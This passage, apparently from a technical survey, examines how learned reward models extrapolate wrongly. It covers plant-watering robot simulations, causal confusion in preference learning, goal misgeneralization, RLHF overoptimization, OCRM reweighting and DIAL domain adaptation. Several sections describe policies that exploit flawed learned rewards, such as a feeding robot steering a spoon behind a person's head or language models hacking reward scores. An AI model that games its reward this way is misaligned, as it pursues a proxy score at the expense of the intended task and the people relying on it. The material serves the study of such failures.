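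Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2020) used unlabeled experience differently in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. Their robot learns from unlabeled practice how many steps separate one situation from another. A person then indicates the goal by choosing between outcomes, and the robot is rewarded for getting closer to it. They taught a physical robot hand to turn a valve from camera images with only ten such choices. Because the person indicated the goal directly, the robot did not have to infer it from the unlabeled data. But the experiment did not test generalization from labeled conditions to different unlabeled ones.

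Other work has returned to supervised reward models and relies on pretraining to make them more general. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) uses human labels to fine-tune Flamingo, a large model trained on images and text, to judge whether an attempt succeeded. This model does not have to contrast every home trial with the lab, so it avoids S3G's incentive to recognize the lab. Its judgments in a new home still depend on how well its pretraining and labeled examples cover what happens there.

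## Simulated experiments in which learned rewards extrapolate wrongly

A reward model fitted to measured rewards or comparisons avoids S3G's incentive to recognize the lab. However, it can still learn a rule that fits every labeled situation but gives wrong scores in others. Simulated experiments let researchers find the cause of such errors.

### Watering plants on both sides of a room

Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulated their plant-watering robot in a room of 10 by 10 squares with eight plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for watering the floor. It trains two neural networks together. One is a reward model, fitted only to steps where the robot saw its reward. The other estimates the total future reward of each action, using the reward model's predictions in place of measured rewards.

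In a preliminary test, the robot could check its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward model, it soon stopped checking and continued to water correctly. A version that treated unseen rewards as zero kept checking all the time, and one that discarded steps with unseen rewards checked whenever it watered a plant.

In the half-room test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered correctly in both halves and, averaged over ten runs, earned about the same in each. This problem is formally unsolvable because the labels are also consistent with a rule that plants on the right should stay dry. The network succeeded because similar views did earn similar rewards. Its input is centered on the robot, so a plant looks much the same on either side. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small remaining difference to the walls, which appear in different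 positions. The result also depends on when training stops, since the robot's rewards declined in both halves when training went past 5 to 7 million steps.

### Watering cacti

The researchers then added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the robot never encountered this penalty because the left half had no cacti. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants beside them, even though its inputs represented the two differently.

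The linear model from the discussion of function approximation makes the same mistake. It predicts a reward of 0.4 for watering a cactus, when the true reward is −1, because a cactus, (0, 1, 1), shares one feature with an ordinary plant, (1, 1, 0), and the model gives credit for that feature. The linear model only illustrates the error, since the actual reward model is a convolutional network that receives six values for each square in an 11-by-11 window.

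### Planning for the worst reward models

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained an ensemble of 500 reward models and used the k-of-N method described earlier. This method draws $N$ models from the ensemble and improves the current policy under the $k$ models that give it the lowest expected total reward. A 1-of-10 policy is very cautious, while a 10-of-10 policy uses the average of all ten models.

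Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) introduced this use of the method in *Learning to Be Cautious*. They trained reward models on pictures of handwritten digits. An agent earned 1 for naming the digit, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for asking for help. When shown pictures of clothing instead, a policy based on a single reward model asked for help less than 2% of the time. A 1-of-20 policy asked for help with 89% of the clothing pictures and almost never with digits.

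That figure comes from optimizing the policy for each picture separately. When the researchers optimized one policy for all the clothing pictures together, the rate fell to 29%. A reward model can score guesses low for one picture and high for another, so averaging the scores over many pictures removes some of the disagreement between models.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested the method in a "botanical garden". The left half now contained cacti as well as ordinary plants, so the robot could learn the penalty for watering cacti. The right half also contained new types of plants. The table shows how often the robot watered each type per episode of 100 steps, averaged over 30 runs. For comparison, it also shows the linear model's scores after refitting with the cactus label, which changes the model's weights from 0.6, 0.6 and 0 to about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93.

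| Plant | Linear score | Single reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 1.00 | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, right half | 1.00 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, (1, 0, 0) | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, (1, 1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New, (0, 1, 0) | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New, (1, 0, 1) | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
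| New, (0, 0, 1) | −1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The linear model gives a high score to only one new type, (1, 0, 0), which is also the only new type the robot watered often. This type has the feature that ordinary plants have and cacti lack, and it doesn't have the feature unique to cacti.

The cautious policies watered this type about a fifth as often as the policy based on a single reward model, and they watered ordinary plants more often. Most of the reduction came from averaging, since the 10-of-10 policy alone cut the rate from 4.01 to 1.23. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, however, because the 95% interval for the single-model rate runs from 0.81 to 8.02. Compared with that range, the 5-of-10 policy's rate of 0.82 could be anywhere from no reduction to a reduction of about 90%.

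The paper gives no true reward for the new types, so the results show that the robot became more cautious but not that it made better decisions. They also don't show whether caution would have prevented the original mistake with cacti, because the robot could now see the penalty for watering them. In the linear model, whether caution would have prevented it depends on how much the starting weights vary. If the weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero, the 500 predictions for an unseen cactus would have a standard deviation of 0.12 around 0.4, and nearly all would favor watering it. If the weights had a standard deviation of 0.5, about a quarter of the predictions would be negative. The lowest of ten would average about −0.54, so a 1-of-10 robot would usually leave the cactus alone.

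### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

Learned rewards can also fail without new objects, because training a policy on them leads the policy into new situations. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

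For each task, the researchers recorded 324 attempts by a trained policy, with varying amounts of random movement added. They used the true reward to compare every pair of attempts, which gave 52,326 comparisons without any human error. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model and trained a new policy on its scores. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
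|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The test comparisons came from separate attempts, so the reward models had not merely memorized their training data. But the researchers generated those attempts in the same way as the training data, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models will judge behavior that a new policy discovers.

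To check whether policy training was at fault, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both policies. If training had failed to find good behavior, the learned reward should have given a higher score to the policy trained on the true reward. Instead, it gave the worse policy the higher score on every task:

| Task | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on it | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward |
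|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The optimizer had found behavior that scored very highly under the learned reward, so the reward was wrong. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. The same check gave a different result for the half-cheetah, a running robot. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191 under that reward, while the better policy scored 816, so the poor running was mainly a failure of policy training.

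Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3% but made little difference to scratching, where success never exceeded 1.3%.

### How wrong rewards fit the labels

In the feeding task, nearly all recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, in centimeters, with negative values in front of it. If we ignore the other parts of the reward, the true reward is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. A reward model that uses $d$ instead gives the same scores in front of the face, such as −30 at 30 centimeters and −10 at 10 centimeters. But 20 centimeters behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the model's score is +20. Tien and colleagues' robot learned to move the spoon toward the back of the person's head, and sometimes behind it.

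The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Its reward model received several irrelevant inputs, called distractor features, including joint speeds. In the recorded attempts, higher speeds went with slightly higher rewards, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. With a weight of 0.01, for example, a speed of 10 adds only 0.1 to the score, which hardly affects any comparison, but a speed of 1,000 adds 10, which can outweigh everything else.

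Removing distractor features one by one improved the reaching robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, because the reward in that task depends on the spoon's position.

Missing inputs can be just as harmful. In another feeding test, the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so sensors that are good enough for the policy may not be good enough for the reward model.

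A network may have all the relevant inputs and still fail to combine them. A successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right place, move far enough from its last point of contact and press gently enough. The reward model had inputs measuring all three conditions but didn't learn the rule. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch.

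Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, a metric that ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. A distance of zero means the rewards are equivalent. On the reward model's training data, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 compared with 0.233). In the situations that arose during policy training, the larger network was farther from the true reward (0.707 compared with 0.598). An engineer choosing between them using only labeled data would probably have chosen the larger network, even though it extrapolated worse.

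### Attempts to correct the reward

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies in preliminary tests. First, they penalized the policy for leaving the distribution of the labeled data, using a classifier to estimate how far it had moved. This made performance even worse, apparently because the policy also exploited the classifier's errors. Second, they collected new comparisons during policy training. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten attempts by the latest policy with each other and with the original recordings, then updated the reward model. The model's test error remained very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

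*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. Good recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. Choosing comparisons more carefully may help prevent this error.

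Their method selects the recording whose place in a ranking should reveal the most about the reward model's weights. Once a rater has placed it, the researchers know how it compares with every recording already in the ranking. In a task with lava between the agent and the goal, the average return rose from 8.70 with ordinary comparisons to 17.65. The standard deviation over five runs fell from 12.83 to 1.97, because the reward model learned the irrelevant cue less often. The statistical evidence for the improvements is modest, and every method did poorly on a task that required going to a particular door.

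In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to favor handling the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same color. The accuracy of a model trained on images of a pulling task fell from 100% to 5.3% when the researchers swapped the colors. The model had learned to reward the color, so after the swap it favored the smaller cube almost every time.

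Hwang and colleagues turn the rater's reason, "the cube is larger", into a vector $\psi$ and each attempt into a vector $\phi$. They then separate out the part of $\phi$ that points in the direction of the reason:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

For example, if the two coordinates of $\phi=(3,2)$ represent size and color, and $\psi$ points along the size axis, then $\phi_{\parallel}=(3,0)$. Training requires this part to explain the rater's choice. The stricter version of the method also pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for both attempts.

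This raised accuracy on the pulling task to 98.0% with the colors swapped. Part of the improvement came from training on four tasks together, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the others. Joint training without reasons reached 58.7%. The experiment used automatically generated reasons that were always correct, but human raters may give incomplete or mistaken ones.

The failure rates in these studies don't indicate how often learned rewards go wrong outside simulators. Hwang and colleagues deliberately made color a perfect predictor of size, and Tien and colleagues selected tasks on which the problem occurs. False cues in real data might be weaker or much more numerous. In a simulator, researchers can show that a particular cue caused a particular error by removing the cue and measuring the true reward again.

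### When the reward is right but the policy learns the wrong goal

A policy can pursue the wrong goal even if its training reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin earned 10 points and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

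Scoring the bad behavior with the training reward shows whether the policy or the reward is wrong. In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin earns nothing, so the reward is right and the policy is wrong. In the feeding task, moving the spoon behind the head earns a high learned reward, so the reward is wrong. More training in the new conditions could correct the CoinRun agent if the true reward were available there, but training the feeding robot further on its learned reward would reinforce its mistake.

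An agent can observe the correct reward and still act wrongly if its policy has not learned to respond to that reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, the agent could follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed the bot. The agent's observations included the negative rewards it received, but it was no longer training and did not change its behavior.

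The details of training can affect which wrong goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that 108 agents trained in other mazes tended to choose objects by shape instead. Those choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

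More varied training can reduce goal misgeneralization. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of Langosco and colleagues' training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be exceptions like these in two of their three environments. They also tested methods that favor high-regret levels, where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. In a maze where cheese was usually in one corner, these methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere.

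Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one. This assumption can fail when only a learned reward is available. If the plant-watering robot's reward model predicts 0.4 for watering a cactus, the regret of a robot that waters every cactus appears to be zero, so regret would not lead the method to select more rooms with cacti.

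## Reweighting reward models as a language model changes

During RLHF, the policy starts to write answers unlike any that people compared. The reward model's scores can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, a problem called overoptimization. Importance weighting looks like a natural remedy because developers can calculate any answer's probability under a language model and therefore don't need a classifier to estimate the weights.

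### Measuring overoptimization

Having people judge the answers throughout training would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller reward models to these labels, optimized policies against them, and scored the results with the gold model.

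They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial policy $\pi^1$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi^1)$ over the new policy's answers. In best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score followed the formula $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain is largest at a KL divergence of 4, reached by choosing the best of about 147 answers, and falls to zero at a divergence of 16. In reinforcement learning, the gain followed $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, and the gold score again rose and then fell.

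Some of the gap between predicted and true reward would exist even without a distribution shift. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring answers also selects for noise, so each 2-point increase in the reward model's score raises the gold score by only 1 point on average. But this noise would only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in gold score mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For instance, longer answers may always be better in the labeled data but stop being better beyond a certain length.

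### The argument for refitting the reward model

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) treat overoptimization as covariate shift. A reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly needs different parameters for different inputs, like the straight line in the soup example. Standard RLHF finds the best parameters for answers from the initial policy, $\pi^1$. Even with unlimited labels, these usually aren't the best parameters for answers from the current policy, $\pi^i$, so the estimate is inconsistent. The policy updates that depend on it are generally inconsistent too, and training may never reach the best policy.

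Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), reuses the original comparisons but weights each one by how much more probable it has become. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{P(x)\,\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

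The probabilities of the prompt and of the raters' preference cancel because training changes neither. If the policy is now three times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama also prove an error bound. With $N$ comparisons and no weight above $W$, the refitted model's loss on the current policy's answers exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

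$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+WC_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C_\ell$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the reward models under consideration can fit random labels, and it normally shrinks as $N$ grows.

The bound approaches zero as developers add comparisons, but it is proportional to $W$. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the experiments, the square-root term at 95% confidence exceeds $C_\ell$ once $W$ is above 194, and the bound then provides no guarantee. Even best-of-14 sampling could push $W$ above 194, because it can make a single answer up to 14 times as probable and a pair of answers up to 196 times as probable.

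### Why nonzero probability is not enough

Importance weighting formally requires that the initial policy could produce any answer the new policy writes. This always holds for language models, because they assign probabilities to tokens, or pieces of text, with a softmax function, which never gives a token zero probability. But a finite dataset may contain hardly any of the answers the new policy is likely to write.

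Suppose each answer involves 50 independent choices between two phrasings. The initial policy uses the first phrasing 50% of the time, and the new policy uses it 72% of the time. The KL divergence between the policies is only about 5 nats per answer. A pair of answers involves 100 choices, and slightly more than half of the new policy's pairs use the first phrasing at least 72 times. Only about six in a million of the initial policy's pairs use it that often, so a dataset of 278,496 pairs would contain about two. With full weights, those two comparisons would have to represent more than half of the new distribution.

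If the new policy uses the first phrasing 90% of the time, the divergence is 18, and the dataset will almost certainly contain no pair with 90 or more such choices. The OCRM paper plots training runs on a divergence scale that goes up to 80.

Tang and colleagues' error bound depends on the average squared weight, so it reflects this difference between formal and practical overlap. They split their factor $C$ into one part for changed prompts and another for changed answers, and they calculate the answer part using the prompt with the worst coverage. In the 72% example, the answer part is about 83, so a small average error on the labeled data could become very large.

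To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama combine relative and flattened weights:

$$w=\left(\frac{p_i}{\alpha p_1+(1-\alpha)p_i}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_i$ are the pair's probabilities under the initial and current policies. In this formula, $\alpha$ is the share of the old distribution, whereas in Kimura and Hino's it is the share of the new one. The fraction can't exceed 10, so the weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. There is no comparable lower limit, but a pair would have to become about $10^{301}$ times less probable before its weight fell to one half.

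The table shows the weights in the 72% example for a typical old pair, with 50 uses of the first phrasing, and a typical new pair, with 72.

| Weights | Typical old pair | Typical new pair | New pair's weight relative to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.00002 | 22,000 | 1 billion times |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.03$, $\alpha=1$ | 0.72 | 1.35 | 1.9 times |
| Main experiments, $\eta=0.001$, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.989 | 1.002 | 1.01 times |

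The main experiments therefore came close to fitting the reward model without weights. The error bound assumes full weights, so it does not apply to these experiments. The paper compares its choice of $\eta$ to averaging the probability ratios over the 106 tokens of an answer. For a pair of such answers, that would require an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005, so the actual weights are even flatter.

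### The procedure and its results

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so OCRM works in stages:

1. Collect comparisons of answers from the initial policy, and fit a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 generated answers, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the policy at the start of the stage.
3. Compute new weights for the original comparisons and refit the reward model.
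4. Reset the optimizer and the network that estimates expected rewards, then return to step 2.

Standard RLHF keeps the initial policy as the reference for the KL penalty, but OCRM moves the reference at each stage because the refitted reward model should be accurate near the latest policy.

The researchers compared OCRM with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to label the comparisons and later to judge how often each policy's answers beat reference answers. In a separate check, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano for both tasks. The improvement from 62.9% to 73.6% for Pythia 1B is an average over three random seeds, while the other results come from single runs.

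| Task and model | Initial policy | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% (GRPO) | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
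| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| Summarization, Pythia 1B, GPT-4.1 nano | 30.1% | 57.0% | 62.9% | 70.4% |

For the 6.9B model, both methods used GRPO, a variant that estimates expected rewards by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

OCRM did better in every row, and with three stages it trained on as many generated summaries as PPO. The extra fitting made the whole process take 19% longer. The GPT-4.1 nano result suggests the improvement doesn't depend on one gold model. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B may be partly due to a poor PPO run, since a simpler method that trains directly on the comparisons reached 64.8%. The gains on the chatbot task were only about 3 points.

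### What caused the improvement

OCRM changes the reward model, the KL reference and the optimizer state, so the researchers also tested some of these changes separately. Each result comes from one run with Pythia 1B on summarization.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

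Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 9 for two-stage OCRM and 12.1 for three-stage OCRM. The paper doesn't state how many times this version moved its reference, so either comparison could be the fair one. The remaining difference of 1.1 or 4.2 points could be chance, since the standard deviation across seeds in the main experiment was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM.

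Weakening the KL penalty in PPO raised the gold score, but not to OCRM's level. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty tied to the initial policy acted like stopping training early. The penalty changed how far the policy moved from the initial policy, but not the gold score at a given distance.

Stronger weights did not consistently raise the win rate in tests with two stages. The win rate was 74.3% at $\eta=0.001$, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, all with $\alpha=1$, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the weights were responsible for much of the improvement, stronger weights might help more. Stronger weights also make the fit noisier, so these results don't rule out a benefit, but they provide little evidence that the weights caused the improvement.

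The theory calls for a new reward model after every policy update, but refitting every 25,000 or 50,000 answers worked worse than refitting every 100,000. The researchers suspect that the network estimating expected rewards was inaccurate just after each reset.

The paper doesn't include a decisive test, which would refit the reward model with equal weights at each stage and move the KL reference as before. It also doesn't report whether the refitted language reward models agreed with the gold model more often on the current policy's answers, as they should if weighting works.

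It does make that comparison in an example with two-dimensional actions and full weights. Refitting made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and training came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated. Weighting is useful in this example because the reward model, a network with four hidden units, is too simple to fit the wavy true reward, and because the initial policy covers almost every possible action. Even in the corners of the permitted square, the policy's probability density is 4% of its density at the center.

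A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), supports a different explanation for the language results. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues studied the moved reference without reweighting. They found that it leads the policy to flatter regions of the learned reward, where small changes to the policy have little effect on the score, and that the reward model is more accurate there.

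Their theory assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most 0.2, but the reward model scores them 2 points apart. The model then predicts that raters will choose one of them 88% of the time, when the correct figure is at most 55%. A policy on a sharp peak of the learned reward produces more such pairs. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the policy's gradient:

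$$J(\pi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|^2.$$

Here $J$ is the average learned reward. In the experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty. The theory assumes continuous actions rather than text, and it doesn't exclude regions where the learned reward is flat but wrong. Still, these results show how a policy can get more accurate scores without any change to the reward model.

### Other methods that use no new labels

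Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) multiplies each comparison's loss by the current probabilities of both answers. This gives more weight to comparisons between answers the policy is likely to write, but a correct importance weight also divides by the answers' initial probabilities.

For example, suppose one answer's probability has risen from 1% to 2% and another's has fallen from 20% to 10%. WPO gives them factors of 0.02 and 0.1, so the second counts five times as much as the first. The correct factors are 2 and 0.5, so the first should count four times as much as the second. In the OCRM experiments, WPO beat DPO in three of six settings and did worse in the other three. OCRM with three stages beat both in all six.

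*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) also applies importance sampling to methods like DPO, which can overoptimize even without a separate reward model. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang et al.) instead learns the weights, adjusting them to improve the reward model's performance on a validation set. If the policy has changed, that set must contain comparisons between answers like the ones the policy now produces.

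Another approach is to label the new answers automatically. In the version that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a language model groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four answers, the method labels one of them as better than an answer from another group. This can reinforce a mistake that the policy makes often. The method scored lower than PPO in three of four settings, including summarization with Pythia 1B (57.1% against 62.9%), although the researchers had to write their own implementation of it.

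In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) labeled the answer the reward model scored highest for each prompt as better than the one it scored lowest. These labels repeat the reward model's existing rankings, including its errors. Updating only the reward model's final layer on them raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 chatbot from 29.5% to 32.0%, but the same approach lowered the win rate on summarization from 75.2% to 67.0%.

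The full method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal values that the language model computes while processing an answer. R2M reached 35.6% on the chatbot task and 81.0% on summarization. The reward model's accuracy on separate labeled comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, so the hidden states apparently added useful information. But these comparisons came from a fixed dataset, so they don't directly measure the reward model's accuracy on new answers from the trained policy.

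### When to collect new comparisons

Reweighting can't add information about answers that nobody compared. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what any method can achieve with a fixed set of comparisons. In their model, the average improvement over the initial policy is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful divergence by at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

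The limit applies however developers fit the reward model, so it covers reweighting too. But the theoretical model assumes that different answers have independent rewards, so a reward model can't generalize from one answer to another. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, improvement did grow roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though growth proportional to $\ln M$ fitted almost as well in some settings.

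Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d\ln k$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes more frequent updates to a model that scores written critiques. Each training iteration first updates that model on human-labeled examples, then uses it to score the rest.

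Labeling only answers from the latest policy may miss some of the reward model's errors. If the reward model underrates a type of good answer, training steers the policy away from it, and new samples will rarely include it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes keeping more of the answers that are unlikely under the optimized policy, so that people label some of those too.

Where correct answers are known, developers can check the reward against them throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports such a check on 25,600 answers per run from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so there was no sign of overoptimization. For open-ended answers, people would have to judge samples from the policy as it changes.

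## Carrying language reward models to unlabeled domains

A chatbot's reward model also receives unfamiliar inputs when prompts come from another language, subject or level of difficulty. Developers may have thousands of rated answers in English and none in Korean, but unlabeled Korean text is easy to obtain. Researchers have used such text to adapt the reward model, had it labeled by a stronger model, or relied on the reward model to generalize without it.

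### How DIAL matches two domains

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) combines a Bradley-Terry reward model with feature matching. Its method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), uses labeled comparisons from one domain and unlabeled prompts and answers from a new one. The language model Gemma-2b turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. A linear reward head converts the embedding into a score. A second small network, the critic, measures how far apart the two domains' embeddings are.

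The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to match the other. If every Korean embedding lay 3 units from its English counterpart in the same direction, the distance would be 3. The KL divergence would be infinite if the two sets did not overlap, so it could not show whether they were getting closer. The Wasserstein distance also equals

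$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_d\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[d(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[d(z)]\big),$$

where $d$ can be any function whose output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The critic learns to approximate the best $d$. One training step, with English as the labeled domain and Korean as the new one, works as follows:

1. Load a batch, such as four English comparisons and four Korean examples, and compute the embeddings.
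2. Keep the language model fixed and train the critic to give English embeddings higher outputs than Korean ones. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1.
3. Keep the critic fixed and adjust the language model to reduce the difference between the average outputs.
4. Adjust the language model and the reward head to score the preferred English answers above the rejected ones.

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound. Let $e$ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice, and let $K$ be the most its score can change per unit of distance. Then

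$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{labeled}}+\frac{K}{2}\,W_1.$$

The bound assumes one true reward function for both domains, so it does not apply if Korean readers prefer shorter answers than English readers do.

A shared reward function is not enough, however. Suppose each answer has a position on a line and the reward model's score is four times that position. The labeled answers are at 0 and 1, and the one at 1 is better, so the error is $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.018. The new answers are at 0.01 and 1.01, but the one at 0.01 is better. The labeled and new answers are only 0.01 apart, so the bound is 0.038, but the actual error is 0.982. A single reward function can produce both rankings. The bound fails because its proof doesn't include how the true reward determines which answer is better. The theorem also uses the distance between texts, which training cannot change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance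 between embeddings. A small distance between embeddings is reassuring only if texts with similar embeddings have similar true rewards.

### Four transfer tests

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a reward model trained only on the labeled domain and with two variants that add a language-modeling task. One variant learns to generate the preferred answers from the labeled domain, and the other learns to predict text from the new domain. An oracle was trained on preference labels from the new domain. The table shows averages over the datasets in each test.

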